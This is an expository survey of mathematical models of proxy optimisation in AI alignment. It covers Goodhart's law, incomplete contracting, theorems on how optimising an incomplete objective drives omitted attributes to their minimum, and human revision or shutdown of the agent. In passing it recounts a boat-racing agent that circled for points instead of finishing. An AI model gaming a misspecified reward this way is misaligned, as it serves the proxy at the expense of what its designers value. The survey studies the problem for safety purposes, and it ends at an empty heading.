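# Formal models of proxy optimisation in which a human periodically revises the objective

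## The human, the agent and the incomplete objective

Proxy optimisation is the practice of improving a simple, measurable quantity in place of what someone actually values. Schools raise test scores and governments pursue gross domestic product because education and welfare are hard to measure. Similarly, people who build artificial agents write down an objective that a machine can compute, which usually covers only part of what they want. A small body of mathematical work addresses when optimising such a proxy hurts the person who chose it, and whether that person can avoid the harm by changing the proxy or stopping the agent along the way.

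In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of these models, Neth imagines a university department that measures research success by its number of publications and sets out to maximise that number. At first, research success rises with the publication count. But time is limited, so the staff begin to sacrifice qualities the count does not measure, such as originality and significance. Eventually they publish large numbers of variations of the same article, and research success falls while the count keeps rising.

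Real universities come close to this. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 management article, observes that society hopes professors will teach well but rewards them almost entirely for research. Publications are easy to demonstrate and impress other universities, whereas good teaching is hard to document. Kerr also describes an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Because underpaid policyholders complained and overpaid ones mostly kept quiet, new employees soon learned to pay when in doubt. Both problems can arise from people responding sensibly to their rewards, without laziness or dishonesty.

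### Older versions of the idea

The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in the 1970s while writing about British monetary policy. In the wording Goodhart (2006) still used, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. McIntyre (2000) explains that this happens in the monetary case because financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of asset. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The adage is useful, but it leaves open how much pressure a measure can stand, and whether the person who set the target ends up worse off than before or merely gains less than they had hoped.

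Economists have studied the same problem in contracts. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world, but economists and legal scholars have held for decades that people can rarely write one. The parties cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot enforce terms that depend on facts they cannot check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that designers of reward functions (the rules that assign a numerical score to an artificial agent's behaviour) face nearly the same obstacles. Designers leave out what no available learning method can handle, much as people leave out of contracts what a court cannot verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and not just the result of carelessness. One of their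 examples is a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a learning system for points, and the system learned to score highly by circling around the targets without ever finishing the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about agents with several tasks, only some of which are measurable. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they shift effort away from tasks such as teaching creative problem-solving, and a flat salary may serve the school better. This is very close to the mechanism in the models below, where effort or some other resource is limited, so putting more into the measured task leaves less for the others. The economists' remedy is to weaken the incentive, while the models below let the agent optimise the proxy fully and leave the human to decide what goes into the proxy and, in some versions,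 when to change it.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considers a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. A proof would have to establish when the system sets variables to extreme values and when the result is undesirable.

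### The model

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model that lets one replace those words with conditions. The model has two parties, a human and an agent (which the paper calls a "robot"). The human cares about the state of the world but can only change it through the agent.

A state is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. An attribute is a measurable aspect of the world that the human cares about. For the department, the attributes might be the number of papers, their originality, their significance and the quality of the teaching, so L would be 4. True utility, U, is a function that takes this list and returns a number for how good the state is. U can be as complicated as one likes, and Neth points out that it can include concerns such as fairness. He also notes that if the attributes are the well-being of different people, the model assumes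 that someone has already settled how to weigh one person against another. The human cannot write U down in full and give it to the agent.

U is assumed to be continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Continuity means that a very small change in the state changes the value of U only very slightly. Strictly increasing means that, with the other attributes unchanged, more of any one attribute is always better, however much of it there already is. Anything bad therefore has to be listed in reverse, for example as quiet instead of noise.

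The constraint function, C, describes what limited resources allow. A state is feasible only if C is at most zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that C, like U, is continuous and strictly increasing. Continuity means that C does not jump when attributes change slightly. Because C is strictly increasing, improving any attribute uses up some of the resource, such as the researchers' working hours, and lowering an attribute always frees some for the agent to use elsewhere. Suppose that journals accepted original papers so much more readily that originality saved the researchers as much time as it took. Then cutting originality would free nothing, and the model would not describe that department.

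Each attribute i also has a lower bound, b_i. A state is feasible if and only if C(s) ≤ 0 and every attribute is at or above its bound. The world begins in a feasible initial state, s(0).

The human chooses J of the L attributes, with J smaller than L, and gives the agent a proxy utility that depends only on those J. The other attributes are called unmentioned. In the department example, J is 1 and the proxy includes only the number of papers. Neth calls this kind of proxy a subset proxy, and notes that proxies can fall short in other ways. Someone might include every attribute but not know the right weights, and so just add them up. Or they might track something they do not care about because they believe it correlates with something they do. The basic model covers neither case, though Neth shows that a relaxed version can cover the second.

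The agent moves the state continuously through time. If f(u) is the rate at which the attributes change at time u, the state at time t is

s(t) = s(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(u) du.

The model requires every state along this path to be feasible and, in the long run, the proxy to approach its highest feasible value, or to grow without limit if no highest value exists. The agent is otherwise a black box. It has no built-in connection to true utility, and the human does not know which path it will take or how quickly it will move. A result about such an agent must hold for every path that meets the two requirements, which makes the general results strong. However, as Neth observes, these results concern the long run. Without further assumptions about the path, they do not establish how soon a loss arrives. The model also contains no uncertainty about the state, so a loss comes from trade-offs that the agent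 carries out successfully, not from bad luck or a correlation that breaks down.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the set-up with a system that recommends content to users. True utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. A state is feasible if the squares of the four attributes add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. (The example satisfies the assumption about C only while the attributes are positive, because the square of a negative number shrinks as the number rises.) The best feasible state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being extremely hard. In their plot, true utility rises, levels off and then drops.

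### A running example

An even smaller example, adapted from Neth, has two attributes, x and y, which can be thought of as happiness and beauty. True utility is U = x + y. A state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, so the constraint function is C = 2^x + 2^y − 20. In Neth's version, neither attribute can go below zero. Each additional unit of an attribute doubles the resources it uses. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

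In the best feasible state, both attributes equal 3.32. Because 2^x and 2^y add up to at most 20, their product, 2^(x+y), is at most 100. So x + y can be at most the base-2 logarithm of 100, which is 6.64, and it reaches that value when x and y are equal. The table compares this state with several others.

| State (x, y) | Resource in use, 2^x + 2^y | Proxy, x | True utility, x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
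| (2, 2) | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| (3, 3) | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| (3.32, 3.32) | 20 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| (4, 2) | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| (4.25, 0) | 20 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The first two rows are the initial states that Neth uses, and both leave some of the resource unspent. An agent that maximises x must end up at the state in the last row, since no feasible state has a higher x. Between the third row and the last, the proxy rises while true utility falls, a stage called overoptimisation.

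The balanced state has higher true utility because of how sensitivity changes with x and y. The sensitivity of an attribute is the gain in true utility per unit of resource spent on it in the current state, or the derivative of U with respect to that attribute divided by the derivative of C. In this example the sensitivity of x is 1/(2^x ln 2), and that of y has the same form. At (4, 2) it is about 0.09 for x and 0.36 for y, so a small amount of resource adds four times as much true utility when spent on y. An agent whose only objective is x instead moves resource from y to x. At (3.32, 3.32) both sensitivities are about 0.14, so no small transfer in either direction increases true utility.

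### A fixed proxy and a revised one

So far the human has acted once, by choosing a proxy, and the agent has then run indefinitely. Results about this fixed-proxy case address whether true utility must eventually fall, regardless of which attributes the proxy includes and which path the agent takes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, true utility ends up below any given level, provided that some attribute left out of the proxy can fall low enough.

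Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns behaviour from numerical rewards, have studied a related case in which the proxy stays fixed but the human may stop the optimisation early. They want to know how far the agent can optimise the proxy before the true reward starts to decline, and how much possible gain the human gives up by stopping before then.

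Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then. Similarly, a designer can give an artificial agent a reward that they intend to rewrite. The designer can spend longer making the objective more complete before releasing the agent, or release it with a rough objective and revise that as information comes in, accepting the risk that the agent does harm in the meantime.

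Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalise this by adding revisions at regular intervals. At each revision the human looks at how the state has changed so far, and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off. A fixed proxy is the special case in which the human always keeps the current one. The human is no longer certain to lose, since they can switch the agent off before it does anything and stay at the initial state. The results about revised proxies therefore concern instead how much true utility the agent can deliver before the human has to switch it off, and what the human must know and how often they must step in to obtain that utility.

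## Why optimising a fixed incomplete proxy ends in a loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse the case where the human chooses a proxy once and never revises it. They first show that the agent pushes the attributes left out of the proxy as low as they can go. They then look for the condition under which the resulting loss to the human must eventually exceed the value of the gains on the proxy.

### Unmentioned attributes end at their lower bounds

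Theorem 1 applies to every proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes. If the agent's path converges to a state s*, every attribute k that the proxy omits is at its lower bound b_k in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some unmentioned attribute k is still above its bound in s*.

1. Lower k by a small amount that keeps it above its bound. Because C is strictly increasing, C falls, and some of the resource is now free.
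2. The proxy does not depend on k, so its value stays the same.
3. Because C is continuous, one can now raise some attribute that the proxy does include, by a small enough amount that C stays at or below zero.
4. The proxy is strictly increasing in that attribute, so the new state has a higher proxy value than s*.

But the agent's proxy value approaches the highest feasible value, so by continuity the proxy equals that value at s*. No feasible state can have a higher proxy value, so the supposition was false.

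In the running example, at (4, 2), lowering y from 2 to 1 frees 2 units of the resource, which lets x rise from 4 to 4.17. Lowering y from 1 to 0 frees another unit, and x rises to 4.25. The process stops there because y can go no lower. True utility falls from 6 to 5.17 and then to 4.25.

Neth points out that the proof requires only the proxy, not true utility, to be strictly increasing in its attributes. The theorem therefore also covers a human who cares only about x but tells the agent to maximise y because they believe the two are correlated. If x and y compete for the same resource, the agent will push x to its minimum, however strong the correlation was beforehand.

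Theorem 1 does not show that the human loses anything. In another of Neth's examples, a state is feasible if x + y is at most 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. Neither attribute can fall below zero, so the agent ends at (0, 5). This puts x, which the proxy omits, at its minimum, but true utility is 10, the highest of any feasible state. A unit of resource always adds twice as much true utility when spent on y as on x, so the human would have chosen the same state.

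### How the loss depends on the lower bound

In the running example, optimising the proxy x leads to a worse state than the best one, and how much worse depends on how far y can fall. Negative values of y represent ugliness. If b is the lower bound on y, then by Theorem 1 the agent ends with y = b. This leaves 20 − 2^b of the resource for x, so x ends at log₂(20 − 2^b).

| Lower bound on y | Final x | Final true utility |
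|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

The proxy can never exceed 4.32, because 2^x can be at most 20. Between the second row and the last, the agent gains 0.07 units of happiness and gives up 100 units of beauty, a loss that its objective does not penalise.

Whether the human ends up worse off than at the start also depends on the initial state. If they start at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, they lose whenever y can fall below 2. If they start at (2, 2), where true utility is 4, they gain slightly when y can fall only to zero, and lose only if it can fall below about −0.26.

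### The loss theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state their general result using the term u-costly, where u is some level of true utility. Optimisation is u-costly if two conditions hold for every path the agent might take. If the proxy value converges to its highest level, true utility must in the long run be at most u. If the proxy value only keeps returning towards that level, with dips in between, true utility must keep returning to u or below (formally, its limit inferior is at most u).

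Theorem 2 is that the following two statements are equivalent:

- For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every number u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy based on fewer than L attributes, and every attribute k that this proxy leaves out, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever b_k is below B.

B is quantified last, so it can depend on the level u, the proxy and the unmentioned attribute. In the running example with proxy x, optimisation is 0-costly once the bound on y is below about −4.32, but for u = −95.68 the bound has to be below −100.

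True utility can never be lower than in the state where every attribute is at its lower bound, so no single world has an unlimited loss if all its lower bounds are finite. The theorem concerns a family of worlds with progressively lower bounds. For any utility level u, however low, some of these worlds end up at or below u. This is weaker than the claim in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's introduction that any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves the human arbitrarily worse off. Their discussion of the theorem is more careful and lists a sufficiently low bound as a second criterion alongside compactness. The paper's supplementary material, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), gives compactness as the only key criterion.

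### What compactness requires

A set of points in Euclidean space is compact if it is closed (it includes its edge) and bounded (it fits inside some finite box). The relevant sets in this model are always closed because C and U are continuous, so they are compact exactly when they are bounded.

The condition therefore concerns all states where C is at most zero, including those that violate the lower bounds. For any level of true utility, there must be a limit to how far one can move in any direction and still find such states at or above that level.

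The running example meets this condition. Neither attribute can exceed 4.32 in a feasible state, so if x + y is at least 0, neither can be below −4.32. All the feasible states with x + y at least 0 therefore fit inside a square. The same reasoning works for any other minimum value of x + y.

The example with the constraint x + y ≤ 5 and true utility x + 2y does not meet this condition, because a higher y can fully compensate for any decrease in x. The states (−6, 5), (−16, 10) and (−26, 15), for instance, all satisfy the constraint and have a true utility of 4. If the proxy is y, a lower bound on x helps the human. With the bound at −10, the agent ends at (−10, 15), where true utility is 20.

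Some proxies can still harm the human in this second world. If the human chose x instead, the agent would push y down to its bound, and final true utility would be 5 plus that bound, which falls without limit as the bound falls. So when compactness fails, some proxies can still be ruinous, but there is no longer a guarantee that all of them are. Neth argues that compactness is both too strong a condition, because it excludes any utility function with a lowest value, and too weak, because the actual bounds may be too high for a loss.

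### Why compactness implies the loss

To prove that the first statement implies the second, we fix a level u, a proxy, an unmentioned attribute k, and the lower bounds of all the other attributes. We call a feasible state within those bounds acceptable if its true utility is at least u. If no such state is acceptable, they all have true utility below u and the proof is finished.

Otherwise the acceptable states form a compact set. A continuous function on a non-empty compact set has a maximum, so the proxy has a highest value among the acceptable states. In the running example with u = 0, it reaches that value at (4.32, −4.32).

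Suppose that the lower bound on k is below the level of k in this state. As in the proof of Theorem 1, the agent can then lower k slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy, reaching a feasible state with a higher proxy value than any acceptable state. Since the agent's proxy value approaches the highest feasible value, it eventually exceeds that of every acceptable state. If the proxy value settles, the agent is from then on always in a state with true utility below u. If it keeps dipping, the agent returns to such states repeatedly. The number B in the theorem can be the level of k in the acceptable state with the highest proxy value.

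This argument does not depend on the agent's method or speed. A more careful path would not help, because any path that fully optimises the proxy must end outside the acceptable states.

### Why the loss requires compactness

For the other direction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that compactness fails at some utility level u and construct a proxy that does not lead to the loss. Under this assumption, there is an infinite sequence of feasible states, all with true utility of at least u, along which some attribute k rises or falls without limit.

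If k rises without limit, k alone can serve as the proxy. The agent can visit the states on the list in order, passing between each pair of neighbours through an intermediate state that has the smaller of their two values for each attribute. The intermediate state is feasible because it is no higher than its neighbours in any attribute. Along this path the proxy grows without limit, yet true utility returns to at least u at every state on the list. Optimisation is therefore not costly at any level below u.

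If k falls without limit, each state on the list is replaced with the best feasible state that has the same value of k. A proxy that rises as k falls is then constructed from all the other attributes, and optimising it leads the agent along a similar path.

This half of the published proof has two gaps. First, the paths can run through states that violate the lower bounds. Second, when k falls, the proof uses the Tietze extension theorem to extend the proxy from the listed states to all others. That theorem guarantees only continuity, while the statement also requires the proxy to be strictly increasing.

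With two attributes, a shorter argument avoids both problems. If neither attribute falls without limit along the list, the path for a rising attribute satisfies any sufficiently low bounds, and the original argument works. Otherwise, let y be an attribute that falls without limit, and let the proxy be x alone. For any state on the list, let the lower bound on y be its value in that state. Every feasible state then has at least as much y as the chosen state, and an agent that maximises x ends up with at least as much x, so true utility ends at u or higher. Since the list contains states with arbitrarily low y, there is no threshold B below which a loss is certain. The same argument works with more attributes if the other lower bounds can also be chosen, but the theorem's wording leaves open whether they can.

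A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, considered Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper close to a restatement of its own condition. In the reviewer's paraphrase, moving arbitrarily far must reduce utility arbitrarily, unless there is a way to move arbitrarily far without doing so. The reviewer added that the result depends heavily on the assumptions of strict increase. This seems a fair description of the mathematics, but the theorem is still useful because it replaces a question about every possible proxy and path with one about the shapes of U and C. It does not explain why those shapes should make far-off trades bad.

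### Diminishing returns as the reason for the condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an economic reason in Proposition 1. Compactness holds if three conditions are met:

- The sensitivity of each attribute never increases as the attribute rises, and it tends to zero.
- U and C are additively separable, meaning that each is a sum of functions of one attribute at a time.
- Raising any attribute by one unit always uses at least some fixed minimum amount of the resource, η, which is greater than zero.

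Sensitivity can fall because people care less about extra units of something they already have plenty of (diminishing marginal utility), or because each extra unit takes more resources to produce (increasing opportunity cost). Additive separability means that the amount of one attribute does not affect the value of another or the resources it requires. This condition would fail for the university department if originality mattered more in significant papers than in trivial ones.

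To see why the proposition holds, suppose the state moves ever further from its starting point in a fixed direction. If no attribute falls, the cost rises by at least η for each unit of increase until the resource runs out, so some attributes must fall to free resource for those that rise. As the rising attributes grow, their sensitivity tends towards zero, while the falling attributes remain at least as sensitive as they were at the start. Beyond some distance T, moving a unit of resource from the falling attributes to the rising ones therefore removes at least a from true utility and adds at most b, where a is greater than b.

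From that point on, the trade loses at least a − b for every unit moved. If V is the total rate at which attributes fall in the chosen direction, true utility at distance t is at most

constant − (a − b) · η · V · (t − T).

This expression falls below any level as t grows. Without the minimum cost η, an attribute might fall forever yet free so little of the resource that the total amount moved stays small.

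The published proof checks only straight lines from the initial state, which is not enough to show that a region is bounded. A thin region that follows a parabola is unbounded, although every straight line eventually leaves it. Measuring each attribute by the amount of resource it uses, instead of in its own units, closes this gap. The constraint is then a limit on a sum, and because sensitivities never increase, the feasible states with true utility of at least u form a convex set, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. An unbounded closed convex set contains a straight line that continues forever in some direction, so checking straight lines is enough for such sets.

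The three conditions are sufficient for compactness but not necessary. The running example meets the first two but fails the third, since each further unit of beauty lost frees only half as much of the resource as the one before. Lowering y from zero without limit frees less than one unit of the resource in total. Compactness still holds because x cannot exceed 4.32 and so cannot make up for the fall in y.

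### The recommender example

In the content recommender, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, and the proxy leaves out diversity and well-being. Suppose no attribute can be negative and the proxy is the plain sum of revenue and engagement quality. The agent reduces diversity and well-being to zero and divides the resource equally between revenue and quality. Each ends at the square root of 50, or about 7.07, so true utility is about 14.1, compared with 20 in the balanced state. If the proxy's weights were very unequal, nearly all of the resource would go to one attribute, and true utility could be as low as about 10.

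In an example constructed for illustration, revenue and quality start at 2 each, diversity at 6 and well-being at 7. The squares add up to 93, and true utility is 17. As the agent moves towards the proxy's maximum, true utility can rise to 20, if the path passes through the balanced state, before it falls to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot this pattern of an early gain and a later loss. Someone who watched only the first part of the path would conclude that the proxy was working well.

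The loss is limited, however, and would stay limited even if the lower bounds were below zero. Pushing diversity below zero increases its square, which uses up the resource instead of freeing it. An agent that maximises the sum of revenue and quality has no reason to do this, so true utility stays at 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2. The set of feasible states is compact, but the model also requires C to be strictly increasing everywhere, and a sum of squares is not. The example therefore illustrates a loss from an incomplete proxy but not the unlimited loss in the theorem.

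### Proxies that include every attribute

A proxy that includes every attribute the human cares about can still lead to a loss if it weighs them differently than the human does. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies of this kind that increase in every attribute. Optimising such a proxy leads to an efficient state, where no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the set of feasible states is bounded, some such proxy brings true utility down to a given level or below if and only if some efficient state is that bad. In one of their examples, a restaurant system's proxy rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and the system may still sacrifice satisfaction completely.

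In the running example with both attributes bounded at zero, the worst efficient states are the two corners, where true utility is 4.25. A proxy with badly chosen weights can therefore do as much damage as one that omits beauty altogether. This changes if y can fall further, for example to −100. An agent that maximises 19x + y, a proxy constructed for this comparison, still ends at (4.25, 0), because below zero the loss of y outweighs the gain in x under the proxy's weights. Maximising x alone would bring true utility down to −95.68, so giving beauty a nineteenth of the weight of happiness is enough to prevent that fall.

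The two results also differ in scope. Theorem 2 applies to every proxy that omits an attribute, while Cross and colleagues prove only that a harmful proxy exists among those that include every attribute. They acknowledge that this does not settle how likely training is to produce such a proxy.

### A loss from too little information

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without attributes or a resource constraint. They say that earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, describes scenarios in which a misspecified objective might lead to catastrophe, but that it remains unclear whether people could easily avoid them. In their model, a designer's values over outcomes are too complex to write down, and the designer gives the agent a proxy that contains a limited number of bits of information about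 those values. The agent knows its environment and picks the course of action that scores best on the proxy.

Marklund and colleagues compare two baselines. An agent that knows nothing about its environment is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. An agent that knows the environment and maximises an arbitrary objective is much worse, since it can reshape the world in ways unrelated to what the designer values. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two baselines.

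They then prove that a proxy must contain a minimum amount of information to keep its expected performance above the threshold. This minimum is the product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The other is one divided by the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. Roughly speaking, the proxy has to identify many safe outcomes because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

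The basic version of this theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the others. Real preferences are more regular than this. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes with equal value, but they still assume independence between the groups. Their conditions are therefore no easier to verify for a real system than compactness and low bounds.

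## Disputed conditions for the loss

Theorem 2 guarantees a loss if compactness holds and some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. Neth thinks these conditions don't explain why proxy optimisation goes wrong and proposes two others based on how balanced the world is. Reviewers of the original paper objected instead to its assumptions about U and C.

### Too weak and too strong

Neth argues that compactness is too weak a condition because it ignores how far attributes can actually fall. In the running example, compactness holds whatever the initial state. With both attributes bounded at zero, however, an agent that maximises x lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25 if it starts at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). In the second case, the human is no worse off than at the start, but might still regret letting the agent run so long, because it could have reached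 (4, 2), where true utility is 6, just by spending the unused resource on x.

Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below. If true utility never drops below some number, then every state with C(s) ≤ 0 has at least that much true utility, and these states form an unbounded set because lowering an attribute never breaks the resource limit. But a bad proxy can clearly harm people even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y in the running example with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), a sigmoid function whose values all lie between 0 and 1. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32), and an agent that maximises x still ends at (4.25, 0), but compactness now fails. He adds that unbounded utility functions cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty.

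Applying Theorem 2 to one level of utility at a time avoids much of this second objection. The proof that compactness implies a loss at level u uses only the set of states with utility at least u. For the sigmoid, that set is compact at every level above 0, and true utility is always above 0. So optimising x still brings true utility below any positive level, provided y can fall far enough.

The guarantee is more limited if the utility from each attribute has its own lower bound. In a constructed example, true utility is the sum of two sigmoids, one of x and one of y. An agent that maximises x leaves the human with about 0.99 however far y falls, compared with 1.93 in the best state. The relevant set is compact only at levels above 0.99, so the theorem does not guarantee that utility falls any lower. This version of the theorem handles bounded utility functions reasonably well, but it does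 not guarantee a loss when the lower bounds are too high.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth's first replacement condition, Minimal Balance, requires every feasible state with the highest true utility to have at least one unmentioned attribute above its lower bound. If it holds, the final state in Theorem 1 cannot have the highest true utility, because all its unmentioned attributes are at their lower bounds.

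Neth's justification comes from bargaining. If each attribute were a party negotiating over a fixed budget, a reasonable settlement would not leave all the parties outside the proxy with nothing. However, the state with the highest true utility may contain none of the attributes outside the proxy. In one of Neth's own examples, a state is feasible if 2^(x+3) + 2^y is at most 20 and neither attribute is negative. True utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Increasing x uses so much of the budget that the best state, (0, 3.58), contains none of it, and an agent that maximises y reaches the same state.

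Almost everything people do falls short of the best state, so falling short of it is also a weak criterion for failure. Actual Balance therefore compares the outcome with the initial state. It holds if some unmentioned attribute k starts above its bound and every feasible state with k at its bound has lower true utility than the initial state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that an agent whose path converges leaves the human worse off than before.

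Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance. Under Actual Balance, the initial state is better than any state with k at its bound. The best feasible state is at least as good as the initial state, so k must be above its bound there. In the running example with proxy x, no state with y at zero has true utility above 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds from (3, 3), where the human ends up worse off, and fails from (2, 2), where the human does not.

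| Example, with lower bounds at zero | Compactness | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example from (3, 3), proxy x | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worse than the start |
| Running example from (2, 2), proxy x | Yes | Yes | No | Better than the start, but not the best |
| Sigmoid of x + y from (3, 3), proxy x | No | Yes | Yes | Worse than the start |
| 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, U = x + 2y, proxy y | Yes | No | No | The best state |
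| x + y ≤ 5, U = x + 2y, proxy y | No | No | No | The best state |

The conditions also differ in how much they depend on the numerical values of U. Compactness still holds after a positive affine transformation, which multiplies U by a positive number and adds a constant. The sigmoid shows that it can fail after other transformations that preserve the ranking of states. Actual Balance still holds after any transformation that preserves the ranking, because it depends only on which states are better than others. Minimal Balance still holds as long as the same feasible states remain at the top, even if the order of all the others changes.

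One reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper doubted that human values fit on a numerical scale, and pointed out that people's preferences over broad tasks are often only partially ordered. Actual Balance partly addresses this objection because, as Neth notes, it does not require a complete ordering of states.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, though. Theorem 1 puts the unmentioned attributes at their minimum, and the condition adds only that such states are worse than the initial one. The condition is still useful because people can argue about it case by case, for example by asking whether any number of papers could make up for a department's work losing all significance. Neth expects the answer to such questions to be no, on the grounds that the world is already somewhat balanced and there is usually some reason for the way things are.

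The condition is also stricter than necessary when the proxy omits several attributes. In an example constructed for illustration, true utility is x + y + z, a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y + 2^z is at most 20, no attribute can be negative, and the proxy is x. The agent moves from (2, 2, 2) to (4.17, 0, 0), so true utility falls from 6 to 4.17. Yet Actual Balance fails, because with y at zero, x and z could both be 3.25, for a total of 6.50, and the same is true with y and z exchanged. The argument still works under the weaker condition that every feasible state with all the unmentioned attributes at their bounds is worse than the initial state.

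Both balance conditions apply to a particular proxy, whereas compactness covers all incomplete proxies at once. Minimal Balance holds for every incomplete proxy only if every attribute is above its bound in every best state, because a proxy might omit just one attribute. So Neth's conditions fit actual losses more closely, but using them to show that no incomplete proxy is safe requires checking more cases.

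### Proxy loss and the cost of measurement

A proxy that does some damage may still be cheaper than working out what one really wants. To compare the two, Neth defines two measures of proxy loss, assuming that a single state s* maximises the proxy:

- Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best feasible state minus U(s*).
- Actual proxy loss is U(s(0)) − U(s*), where s(0) is the initial state.

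Minimal Balance makes the ideal loss positive, and Actual Balance makes the actual loss positive. The ideal loss is never smaller than the actual loss, because the initial state cannot be better than the best one. In the running example the ideal loss is 2.40 from any initial state. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 (a gain) from (2, 2). If several states maximise the proxy, Neth suggests using the one with the lowest true utility as a worst case.

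Suppose that finding and maximising true utility uses resources worth c, in the same units as U. The human then gets 6.64 − c, compared with 4.25 from using the proxy and, starting from (3, 3), 6 from doing nothing. Maximising true utility beats using the proxy if c is below 2.40, the ideal loss, but beats doing nothing only if c is below 0.64, the ideal loss minus the actual loss. If c is 2, it yields 4.64, so the human should do nothing. Starting from (2, 2), doing nothing is worse than using the proxy, so the threshold is 2.40.

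These comparisons require more information about the utility scale than the balance conditions do. From (3, 3), the actual loss is 73% of the ideal loss if true utility is x + y, but 91% if it is the sigmoid of x + y, although both functions rank all states in the same order. A person who can only rank states can therefore establish that a proxy harms them, but not whether avoiding the harm is worth what they would have to give up.

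### How much work the assumptions do

The NeurIPS reviewer who found Theorem 2 close to a restatement of its own condition objected to the assumption that U is strictly increasing, and also to additive separability, which the reviewer called "an incredibly strong assumption". Another reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper said the assumption that U is continuous and strictly increasing was unjustified. These criticisms are not equally fair, because the paper's results do not all use the same assumptions.

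Of the disputed conditions, separability matters least for the loss theorem. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account of the loss, it appears only in Proposition 1, which gives sufficient conditions for compactness. Neither Theorem 1 nor Theorem 2 uses it, so both allow attributes to interact as long as compactness holds. But interactions weaken the economic explanation of why compactness should hold.

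The reviewer who criticised separability also suspected that the results might reduce to linear ones, but guessed that this was not quite true. Proposition 1 does reduce to a linear result. If U is separable, one can measure each attribute by the utility it contributes, which makes U a plain sum. If sensitivity also never increases, each further unit of utility from an attribute takes at least as much of the resource as the one before, so C is convex. The reviewer had recommended presenting the whole paper with a linear U and a convex C, and raised their score when the authors agreed. The published recommender example has that form.

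Neither Theorem 1 nor the half of Theorem 2 that derives a loss from compactness needs U to be strictly increasing. For example, someone may want a room at 20 degrees and 50 per cent humidity, and be less happy the further either number moves from its ideal. Their U is not strictly increasing, but the states they find acceptable fit inside a finite region, so compactness holds automatically. The other half of Theorem 2 uses strict increase in U to help show that some proxies are safe when compactness fails.

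By contrast, a loss is guaranteed only if the proxy keeps increasing. Suppose the human in the running example rewards x only up to 3. At (3, 3), the proxy is already at its maximum, so the agent has no reason to lower y, but it has no reason to maintain y either. The states that maximise this proxy include both the best state and (3, 0), where true utility is 3. Under a proxy with a target, a loss is therefore possible but not guaranteed.

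The reviewers' criticism is strongest for C, because in practice lowering an attribute often frees none of the resource. If staff health deteriorates, a department may soon publish less, so an agent maximising publications would have a reason to protect staff health up to a point. Where attributes support each other, the agent may stop lowering one well before it reaches its lower bound, as can happen in the recommender example. Empirical work is needed to determine how much of what people value competes with a given proxy, and how strongly, because none of the theorems establishes this.

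### When the loss begins

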